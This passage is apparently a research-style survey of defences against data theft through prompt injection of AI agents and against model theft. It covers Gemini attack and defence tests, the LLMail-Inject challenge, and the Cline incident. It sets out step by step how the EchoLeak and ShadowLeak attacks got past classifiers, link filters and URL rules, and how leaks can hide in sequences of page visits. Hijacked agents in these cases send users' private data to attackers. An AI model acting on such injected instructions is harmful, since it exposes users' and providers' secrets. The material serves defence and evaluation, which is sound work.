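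The team tested twelve settings, combining three kinds of secret, two functions (e-mail and calendar) and two text formats. On an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and a highly successful attack text cost less than $10 to produce. A secret's length gave it little protection. The best attack in each reset-token setting stole at least 85% of the tokens, although Shi and colleagues describe them as harder to steal because they average 65 characters, while the other secrets have ten at most.

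These tests covered the model alone, without the additional safeguards in Google's products. They also assumed that the model always retrieved the attacker's text.

### Eight added defences

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, one at a time, in the scenario where the attacker wants a passport number written into a calendar event. They first used attack texts developed against the undefended model, then ran the attacks again with each defence in place. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks.

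| Defence | How it works | Attack developed without the defence | Attack developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Describes injection, with examples, before the outside text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Inserts marker tokens throughout the outside text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after the outside text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
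| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds very improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether an injection is present | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Has a separate model read the outside text and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Has a separate model read the user's request and Gemini's response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

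Adaptive attacks did at least as well as non-adaptive ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. They did worse in the other eight, and Shi and colleagues suspect this is because some defences give the search for adaptive attacks misleading feedback without making the model any safer. A real attacker can use whichever text works, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of each defence's weakness. The retrieved data classifier let through 68.2% of non-adaptive attacks but only 14.8% of adaptive ones, so the lower figure understates its weakness.

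That classifier judges whether Gemini's response follows instructions in the outside text, so the attacker's words can manipulate the classifier too. It also raised too many false alarms in earlier tests, flagging 31.1% of harmless cases with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers think this happened because the underlying model was trained to moderate offensive content and the harmless e-mails were spam.

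The user instruction classifier is an analyst model like those described earlier, and it never reads the outside text. Its result of 3.0% is the best in the table, but the test favoured it, because a request for a summary gives no reason to change a calendar event. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would block legitimate calls.

The difference between the warning and the in-context examples seems to come largely from their position. In a separate experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, one attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time when a description of injection came before the e-mail, but 63.4% of the time when the description came after it. A single example of correct behaviour placed after the e-mail lowered the rate to 19.8%. However, moving the instructions made Gemini's summaries of harmless e-mails worse, with an automatic quality score falling from 0.29 to as low as 0.12.

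### Training Gemini 2.5 on the attacks

Google DeepMind also used its attacks to train Gemini 2.5. The team built the training data in three steps:

1. *Write varied conversations.* These covered many tools, subjects and kinds of private data, so that the model would not learn to be careful only in one situation.

2. *Generate attacks that work.* The three attacks above produced a first set of successful texts. A language model then used these as examples to write thousands more in different styles.

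3. *Produce correct responses.* For each successful attack, the team added the warning from the table and collected responses in which the attack failed. The user instruction classifier then filtered these, keeping only responses that ignored the injected instruction and completed the user's request.

Gemini 2.5 learned to copy these responses through supervised fine-tuning. The team also used reinforcement learning, which does not need the third step. The training data included the e-mail function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results show whether the protection extends to a new tool. The table shows how often attacks adapted to each model succeeded in stealing a passport number.

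| Attack | E-mail, Gemini 2.0 | E-mail, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of about 47%. The figure is in percentage points, as the average attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. Much of that fall comes from beam search, which uses random tokens and almost stopped working. The success rates of the two attacks that use ordinary language fell by only 29 points on average. An attacker would choose the tree search, which still stole the passport number in more than half of the e-mail cases and nearly all of the calendar cases.

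The team had also tried 1,799 older attack prompts, with tools that were not in the training data. The prompts' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers point out that this result alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's resistance.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues believe the newer model's greater ability made it more responsive to attacks in ordinary language, which would have hidden part of the training's benefit. Comparing versions of Gemini 2.5 trained with and without the attack data would have settled the question.

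The same comparison is missing for the training's effect on the model's ability. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes the training as having no significant effect on normal tasks. The trained model scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard of language models, which put it level with other leading models at the time. That score doesn't show how the model would have done without the training.

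The training worked better when combined with the warning. In the calendar setting, the tree search had a success rate of 6.2% against the trained model with the warning, compared with 94.6% against the trained model alone and 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning. Most of the protection in this setting therefore came from the warning, a single added instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, so the training did not make Gemini unusually robust by the standards of the time.

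### Success rates for different thefts

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap between old and new attacks on a different company's model. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model, developing them on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, chat and banking environments without being adapted.

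CAISI added attack tasks of its own, including sending all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. It then examined five tasks individually. The simplest was to send a harmless e-mail to a stranger, and another was to send the stranger a two-factor authentication code. The most complicated was to e-mail out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks, and the ransom task had a low one. CAISI warns against dismissing the ransom attack because it rarely succeeds, since a single success would do far more damage than the harmless e-mail.

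The average success rate also rose, to 80%, when CAISI tried each attack 25 times, because the same model can respond differently to the same text. CAISI later reported in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that, in its tests, DeepSeek's models were easier to trick into giving away login credentials than leading American models were.

### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge that Microsoft researchers organised around a simulated e-mail assistant. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions over two phases. They knew in general how the defences worked, but they could not read the assistant's responses and learned only which stages of the attack had succeeded for each submission.

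In the hardest version, the user asks about the second-quarter budget. The assistant searches the mailbox for relevant messages, which may include the attacker's. To win, the attacker must get the assistant to find a profit forecast in a different e-mail and send it to an outside address. The other versions require only a fixed word, so they test control of the assistant, not theft.

Less than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the first phase completed every stage. The assistant retrieved 362,000, and the defences missed 180,000. Of the submissions they missed, 7,200 made the assistant send an e-mail, 6,100 had the right address, and 3,000 also had the right content. The texts that the defences caught were more effective at controlling the assistant, with about 19% triggering an e-mail, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because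 making a text more forceful tends to make it easier to detect, and making it look more ordinary tends to make it less effective.

The next table shows the share of teams that eventually stole the forecast from an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, among those that tried.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
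| TaskTracker, which reads the model's activations | 44.0% |
| Language model asked to flag injections | 31.8% |
| All four together | 16.6% |

Even with every defence switched on, about one team in six stole the forecast. But success took many more attempts against the better defences. In this version of the challenge, successful teams had made an average of 55 earlier submissions against the text classifier and 535 against the language-model judge. These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty.

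For the second phase, the organisers updated the classifier, rewrote the judge's instructions, and blocked texts that resembled earlier attacks. After these changes, no submission got past all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini. The second phase did not include the theft of the forecast, so this encouraging result applies only to sending a fixed word. Abdelnabi and colleagues also cannot tell which changes helped, because they made them all at once.

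In a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers tested the collected attacks on models that had not been in the challenge. The attacks made GPT-5 mini send an unauthorised e-mail 47% of the time and GPT-5, with extended reasoning, 22.8% of the time. The rate for Meta SecAlign was 32%, although it had been below 5% on older benchmarks. The researchers also had a language model rewrite successful attacks to request a file upload to the attacker's server, and 28% of the rewritten attacks worked on GPT-4o.

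More recent models resisted new attacks better. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 attacks based on techniques from the challenge, and these succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the attacks that failed, so an attacker who adapted them would probably have succeeded more often.

### Leaks from working products

Commercial assistants combine several defences, and attackers have to get past all of them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how researchers at the company Aim Security did this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's e-mails and files. The attack starts with a single e-mail from outside. The victim doesn't have to open it or click on anything. She only has to ask Copilot a question later that leads it to retrieve the message. Four safeguards failed in turn:

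1. *The injection classifier.* Microsoft screened incoming text for injections. The researchers worded their e-mail as an ordinary request to a human colleague, and the classifier let it through.

2. *The link filter.* Copilot could not send e-mail, so the researchers had it put the private data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed external links from answers but did not recognise one of the formats in which a link can be written.

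3. *The need for a click.* The address belonged to an image, and the chat window loads images automatically. Requesting the image sent the data along with the address.

4. *The list of permitted sites.* The browser would load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web pages on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The e-mail also told Copilot not to mention it in the answer, so the victim would have seen nothing worse than a broken image.

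Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak was a demonstration on a real product, not a theft. Removing the mail tool would stop the finance manager's agent from forwarding the report, but EchoLeak shows that this may not be enough to stop a leak, because anything that makes a computer contact an outside address can carry data.

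ChatGPT had a related weakness. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers at the security company Radware hid instructions in an e-mail, using white text or tiny letters, and ChatGPT's research agent sent private data from the user's inbox to their server. Radware reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how a Radware researcher got around this rule with a set of fixed addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could spell out the private data by opening the addresses in the right order, without changing any of them. OpenAI fixed this second flaw in December 2025.

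In July 2026, four research teams compromised AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days, according to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026).

### Thefts and attempts outside the laboratory

There are far fewer publicly confirmed thefts than demonstrations. The clearest candidate is from February 2026 and involves Cline, a widely used coding agent. Its developers used a separate AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on Cline's public page. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) showed that an attacker could hijack this agent by posting a report, and then steal the tokens, a kind of password, that the developers used to publish new versions of Cline.

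Writing for Cline, Rizwan (2026) confirms in *Post-mortem* that on 17 February somebody used a stolen token to publish an altered version of the agent. This version also installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

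The token was certainly stolen, but it is less certain that prompt injection played a part. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the sorting agent had no access to the publishing tokens. The attacker would also have had to use the hijacked agent to tamper with stored files that the publishing process later loaded. A report in the AI Incident Database calls this step "suspected". Khan says that he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project, so somebody else carried out the theft. Prompt injection is still the most likely way in, because it was a known route to the token.

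The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool received error messages containing a request for his AI agent to supply his login name, his e-mail address, the location of his code and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud admitted sending such messages, described them as a measure against automated abuse, and promised to stop sending them in that form. There is no evidence that any agent supplied the data. The developer confirmed that the messages came from the company's servers, which shows that an agent can't treat tool output as safe merely because it comes from a service the user chose.

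Criminals also steal data with their own agents, which is a separate problem because there is no user's agent to defend. In September 2026, the Spanish data protection agency reported the country's first personal data breach of this kind (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*).

The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that data theft through hijacked agents is rare. An attacker can hide a successful attack from the user, and in a case like ShadowLeak, the user's company would also miss it in its monitoring.

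### Why a leak is hard to recognise

Users often want their agents to send private data. The finance manager might ask her agent to send her passport number to a travel agency that is booking her flight. An agent that obeyed the warning in the Gemini study would refuse, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may be impractical for this reason. Their user instruction classifier, like other analyst models, has the opposite problem, in that it could allow a theft that resembles the user's request. If a user wants her work e-mails forwarded and an injected instruction changes only the destination, the classifier might allow the call.

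A defence therefore has to judge whether this recipient should have this information for this purpose, and the data alone does not settle that.

Leaks can also be very small. The forecast in LLMail-Inject was a single number, which would fit unnoticed into a polite reply. Software can search outgoing messages for a known passport number, but it will miss the number if the agent has reversed the digits, written them as words or otherwise encoded them. The automatic scoring in the Gemini study and LLMail-Inject would also have missed such a leak.

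The scoring can also hide how close an attack came to succeeding. Shi and colleagues often saw Gemini send the attacker an e-mail containing the word "placeholder" instead of the private data. No data leaked, but the attacker had taken control of the agent, and a slightly better malicious text might have obtained the data.

An attacker can also spread a secret over many actions, as in the second attack on ChatGPT. He does not even need a separate address for each letter. A passport number with one letter and eight digits has 26 × 10⁸, or 2.6 billion, possible values. If the agent chooses between two web pages, its choice can reveal one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Since

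log₂(2.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 31.3

Thirty-two such choices are enough to convey the whole number. An analyst model that checks each action separately would find only ordinary page visits. To detect the leak, it would have to examine the whole sequence and check whether a question about invoices required so many visits.

None of the Gemini results cover leaks of this kind, because each attack needed only one additional function call. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning and the classifiers, which include the two most successful defences in their table, probably fit this simple setting too closely and may do worse against attacks that chain several calls.

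## How well the defences resist model theft

An attacker can steal a model by getting an agent with access to the weight files to copy them out. This is a form of data theft, but the weights of a large model fill about a terabyte, far more than a passport number, which can be leaked through a few dozen page visits. An attacker can also ask the model a very large number of questions and train an imitation on the answers, which is known as extraction or distillation. The defences described so far apply mainly to the first method.

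### An agent with access to the weight files

Most agents could not copy the model they run on. A finance manager's agent, for example, sends text to the model's provider and gets text back, while the weights stay on servers that none of its tools can reach. The agents at risk belong to companies that train or host models. An engineering agent at such a company might move model files between machines and read error messages and problem reports. An attacker who can write one of those reports can ask the agent to send the files to his own server.

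None of the injection tests described above gave the agent model weights to protect, so their success rates do not measure weight theft. The closest test is CAISI's, in which the attack is to make the agent send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

The data-theft tests still provide some evidence about model theft, because in both kinds of theft the agent first has to obey text written by an outsider. Gemini 2.5 still leaked a passport number in more than half of the e-mail cases under the most successful adapted attack, and a model that vulnerable would probably obey some requests for weights too. The size of the weight files doesn't make the agent's part harder, since a single command can copy a file of any size without the agent reading it, whereas leaking a passport number requires the agent to reproduce it correctly in a message.

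Weight theft should be easier for an analyst model to recognise than most data theft, because few user requests require sending weights to an unknown server. The exception is when an agent's job is to move model files, since the attacker then has to change only the destination, and the analyst needs a list of approved servers to detect the change.

The acceptable failure rate is also much lower, because a thief who succeeds once has the whole model permanently. A failure rate of 0.1% per attempt would be excellent in the tests above, but it is poor protection for weights if the thief can try a thousand times.

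### Limits on outgoing traffic

The size of the files helps the defender once the copying starts. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up

10¹² × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

If the network lets out one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second, sending it takes

10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A ten-character passport number takes up ten bytes and would leave in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

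| Limit on outgoing traffic | Trillion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model | Passport number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 80 seconds | under a millisecond |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.2 hours | under a millisecond |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 9.3 days | 1 millisecond |

A usable limit on transfer speed would not delay the theft of the passport number, and would protect a small model only moderately. For a very large model, the limit gives staff days to notice the transfer and stop it, if someone is monitoring transfers.

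A thief can halve the transfer time by rounding each parameter from one byte to half a byte, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality. The rate limit also has to cover all outgoing traffic combined, because ten machines each sending a megabyte a second could copy a terabyte in about 28 hours. Ordinary service sends much less data. A 500-word answer is about three kilobytes of text, so a terabyte is equivalent to some 330 million answers.

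The Frontier Model Forum lists rules on outgoing network traffic among the controls that determine whether data can leave a system. These rules operate outside the model, so an injected instruction that changes what the agent tries to send still can't raise a limit on how fast the network carries it, unless the agent has permission to change that limit. A company should check for this permission before it lets an agent administer its servers.

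Large developers already use this approach. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on the traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. RAND, an American research institute, had published the most detailed guidance a year earlier in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, and sets out five levels of security for different kinds of attacker. Among other measures, it recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. The advice to reduce access applies to agents as well as staff.

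### Why a single query looks legitimate

Distillation is a standard way to train a small model. A developer sends many problems in some field to a large model, the teacher, then fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. It becomes theft, or at least a breach of contract, when someone does it with another company's model against that company's terms.

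The injection defences don't detect model theft through queries, because the thief is the user and has the authority to submit his queries. There is no injected text for a classifier to catch, and no action outside the user's task for an analyst model to stop. The queries are illegitimate because of how he later uses the answers on his own computers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of such a prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might want the same thing. The company says the pattern becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

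Grouping accounts makes a distillation campaign much easier to detect, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an ordinary account sends four prompts of a certain kind each month on average, and an account in the campaign sends six. If the prompts arrive at random, an ordinary account's monthly count has a standard deviation of √4, or 2. Six prompts is then only one standard deviation above average, and plenty of honest customers send more. But 400 ordinary accounts together would send about 1,600, with a standard deviation of √1,600, or 40. The campaign's 400 accounts would send about 2,400, which is 20 standard deviations above the average for ordinary accounts.

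But the provider has to know which accounts belong together. If only 20 of the 400 accounts it groups are in the campaign, the expected total is 1,640, one standard deviation above normal. Much of detecting distillation is therefore linking accounts, and thieves spend much of their effort preventing this.

### PRADA

Research on detecting extraction began with much smaller models. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) studied image classifiers that customers could query over the internet. Thieves then often had few real images, so they sent those first, followed by synthetic ones made by altering the originals slightly. PRADA checks a customer's queries for the regularity this produces.

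1. *Measure distances.* For each new image, the software finds the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same customer that the model put in the same class. It keeps only a selection of the earlier images, to save memory.

2. *Wait for enough data.* Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

3. *Test their shape.* Distances between ordinary images roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A thief who alters every image by a fixed amount produces distances that pile up at a few values. PRADA measures the difference with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

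   *W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

   where *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *x̄* is the mean, and the constants *a*ᵢ come from the values that a normal distribution would produce. *W* is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.

4. *Raise the alarm.* The software flags the customer if *W* falls below a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms on a model that reads handwritten digits. It caught two of the attacks within 30 queries of their first synthetic image. It took 5,560 queries to catch a third attack, which was also slow to copy the model.

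A model that recognises traffic signs was harder to protect. At a threshold of 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but never detected one of the four attacks. At 0.94, it detected that attack after 440 queries but raised false alarms in 0.1% of blocks of 50 harmless queries. That figure excludes the realistic case of a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, for which the higher threshold produced many false alarms. Even at 0.1%, a customer who sent 6,000 harmless queries would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

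Juuti and colleagues also estimated that a thief who hid by adding harmless-looking queries until the distances looked normal would need between 4 and 11 times as many queries in total, a large but not prohibitive increase.

Later attacks lacked the regularity that PRADA detects. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA detected none of 300,000 synthetic images made with a different method. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA is also unsuited to detecting thieves who send ordinary images from another collection. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) found that PRADA's detection rate fell to zero when the queries came from many accounts, because it analyses each account separately.

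PRADA would not work unchanged on a language model, because a language model does not sort its inputs into a few classes. Its later failures are still relevant because they came from assumptions about how a thief would behave, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 that distillers had tried to avoid detection.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI described distillation campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China.

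| Company accused | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers for reinforcement learning, uncensored questions rewritten in a censorship-safe form |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

These totals work out at roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. At three kilobytes per answer, all 16 million exchanges would come to about 48 gigabytes, or two megabytes per account. Agentic coding produces longer answers, but the total is still probably far below the terabyte that someone stealing the model's weights would have to move, and it leaves as ordinary responses to users. Traffic limits are therefore of little use against distillation.

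According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic linked the accounts mainly through evidence outside the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also connected accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each query. It says the metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. It has since built classifiers to detect distillation prompts and tools to detect coordinated accounts, and it has tightened identity checks for the types of account that the networks abused most often.

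Detecting a campaign was not enough to prevent it. MiniMax's was the largest of the three campaigns, even though Anthropic discovered it while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

Google's case was different because the prompts themselves revealed the attempted theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows to users only as a summary. Full reasoning is valuable for training because a student model can learn the steps as well as the answer. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

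The methods used against injection can help with the part of distillation that targets a model's hidden reasoning. A developer can train the model to keep that reasoning private, and a classifier can look for requests to reveal it. Anthropic has built such a classifier. But a thief can also ask the model to explain a finished answer, as DeepSeek allegedly did, and students and programmers make similar requests every day.

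In a memo to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused people linked to DeepSeek of reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers" that hid where the requests came from, according to a Reuters report in The News. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected new methods designed to evade its defences.

### How much the companies' accounts establish

These accounts all come from the companies whose models were targeted. Neither Anthropic nor Google published a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Their totals cover only the campaigns they found, so they show that large campaigns happen and that a provider can detect some of them, but not how many go undetected.

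False positives could be common, because honest customers also send thousands of similar prompts when they test a rival's model on standard benchmarks or process a large archive of documents. Distillers are presumably a small share of customers, so most alerts could be false, as with alerts for rare injections. Evidence such as shared payment methods reduces this risk, but honest customers of the same reseller may also share a payment method.

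Just Security treats OpenAI's disclosure as corroboration of the pattern Anthropic described. The disclosure does support Anthropic's account, since the two companies observed traffic on different systems. But both compete with DeepSeek, and both had political reasons to publicise the matter. Anthropic used its report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, and OpenAI sent its memo to a committee on competition with China. Outsiders can't check the attribution to particular companies without the underlying records. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters's questions about OpenAI's memo.

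People also disagree about whether distillation is theft. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and bases its objection on its terms of service, its regional restrictions and the risk that the copies lack its safeguards. The answer to this question affects what a company may do to a suspected distiller, but not how hard the distiller is to detect.

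### A theoretical limit on watching queries

Some of the difficulty of defending against model theft may be impossible to remove. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed that someone can learn certain functions by querying them while an observer who reads every query and answer learns almost nothing. This result holds if a standard cryptographic assumption is true.

The *learning parity with noise* assumption is that no efficient program can work out a secret set of bit positions from random *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. A string's label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number, except that a small share of labels are wrong.

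A learner that can choose the strings has a much easier task, because it can query one position at a time and repeat each query until the errors average out. However, anyone who reads the queries also learns the secret. Canetti and Karchmer's learner therefore masks its useful queries so that they look random, and keeps the keys needed to interpret the answers. The observer sees what appear to be random examples, which are assumed to be useless for learning the secret.

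They define this secrecy using a simulator, a program that never sees the real queries. If the simulator can use random examples to produce a record that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one, such an observer learns no more from the real record than from random examples.

*Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) describes Karchmer's 2023 work as an application of covert learning to undetectable model stealing. Suppose a provider wants a monitor that reads queries and stops anyone from copying the model, while still letting honest customers use it freely. Karchmer proved that no efficient monitor can do both for every model that a reasonably small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) can represent, unless a strong form of the parity assumption is false.

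Karchmer's proof depends on the parity assumption, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. The attack also requires a thief who can send any string of bits, whereas a useful prompt for a language model has to make sense. The proof rules out a general guarantee that monitoring queries will prevent theft, but it does not provide a way to copy Claude or Gemini undetected, and a monitor could still catch real thieves.

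A real distiller may not need cryptography. If ordinary questions are enough to train the student model, the distiller can send the same kinds of prompts as honest customers, and their text will not reveal the distillation.

The proof also covers only what a monitor can learn from the queries, not from payment records, internet addresses or identity checks, which provided much of Anthropic's evidence. A provider could still charge more or limit each verified customer to too few queries to train a useful student model.

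Comparing records between providers might also help. Holmgren and Jawale (2023), in *Locally Covert Learning*, studied a learner who splits queries among *k* servers. Their method limits what any *k* − 1 of the servers can discover by working together, but not what all *k* could. A distiller who queries the same model through several cloud platforms is in a similar position, so those platforms have some reason to pool their evidence. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers.

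Providers can also alter their models' answers. Google mentions defences that can worsen the performance of a student model trained on Gemini's output, but gives no measurements. Canetti and Karchmer show that, for some of the functions they studied, a learner with a few trustworthy examples can detect altered answers and give up. The learner then has no copy, but the provider cannot trick it into accepting a bad one.

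### Recovering part of a model exactly

An imitation model behaves like the original but has different weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered some of the actual weights of commercial models through the models' normal interface.

They used a feature of the last layer. A language model ends each step with a list of *d* numbers, *h*, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

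scores = *Wh*

The vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, while *d* may be only about 2,000, so each list of 50,000 scores is a combination of the same 2,000 or so patterns. Once an attacker has collected enough lists, every further list is a combination of earlier ones, and the point at which this happens reveals *d*. The patterns also reveal *W*, up to a change of coordinates that the answers don't determine.

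For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage. They also found the hidden dimension, *d*, of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack did not recover the remaining layers, which do most of the computation.

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the scores harder to reconstruct. The changes removed information that the attack needed, so nobody had to identify the attackers. Honest developers also lost some functions they had used.

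Hiding or distorting a model's probabilities does much less against imitation, because the thief can learn from the answers alone. Juuti and colleagues found that returning only an image classifier's chosen label, without its probabilities, had almost no effect on how accurately a copy reproduced its decisions. *D-ADD* makes a similar point about defences that distort the probabilities without changing the top choice, since a thief can discard everything else. A language model's provider cannot hide the top choice, because it is the text that customers pay for.

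## Instructions whose legitimacy the text does not reveal

The defences against injection try to separate an attacker's instructions from everything else the agent reads. This is much harder when the user wants her agent to follow someone else's instructions. Suppose a tenant tells her agent, "Do what the message from my landlord asks." The message asks her to confirm an inspection on Tuesday, pay this month's rent into a new bank account, and send a copy of her passport.

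If a user's agent ignored every instruction in her landlord's e-mail, it would do nothing, which is not what she wants. She has given the landlord some authority, but within limits she never stated. She probably wants the inspection confirmed and may not want to send her passport. The new account given in the e-mail could be genuine, or someone could have broken into the landlord's mailbox. No model or classifier, however good, can determine which from the wording of the message alone.

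### Authority with unstated limits

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents often need to take on new instructions as they work. An agent summarising a software issue, for example, may find that the issue depends on another and sensibly summarise both. The paper distinguishes this from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. Agents usually have poor information about the source, and users seldom say how much the task may change.

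*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested what agents do when a user's permission is vague. In 300 scenarios, a user let another person request certain kinds of action, without saying what was excluded. That person then asked for something the user had not meant to allow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. When the agent had first handled between one and ten legitimate requests from the same person, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%, apparently because the earlier requests showed the agents what the user had meant. The test involved no attacks, and a language model wrote the scenarios, so real users might draw some of the limits differently.

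A classifier that reads only the e-mail has even less information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of business e-mails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, while the other said that an automatic reply would be fine. They measured how often a classifier scores a random e-mail with the false claim higher than a random one without it. Guessing would do this 50% of the time, and the two versions of PromptGuard did it 43% and 59% of the time. Meta built the second version to catch only explicit override tricks, but no classifier could determine from the e-mail whether the user had given permission.

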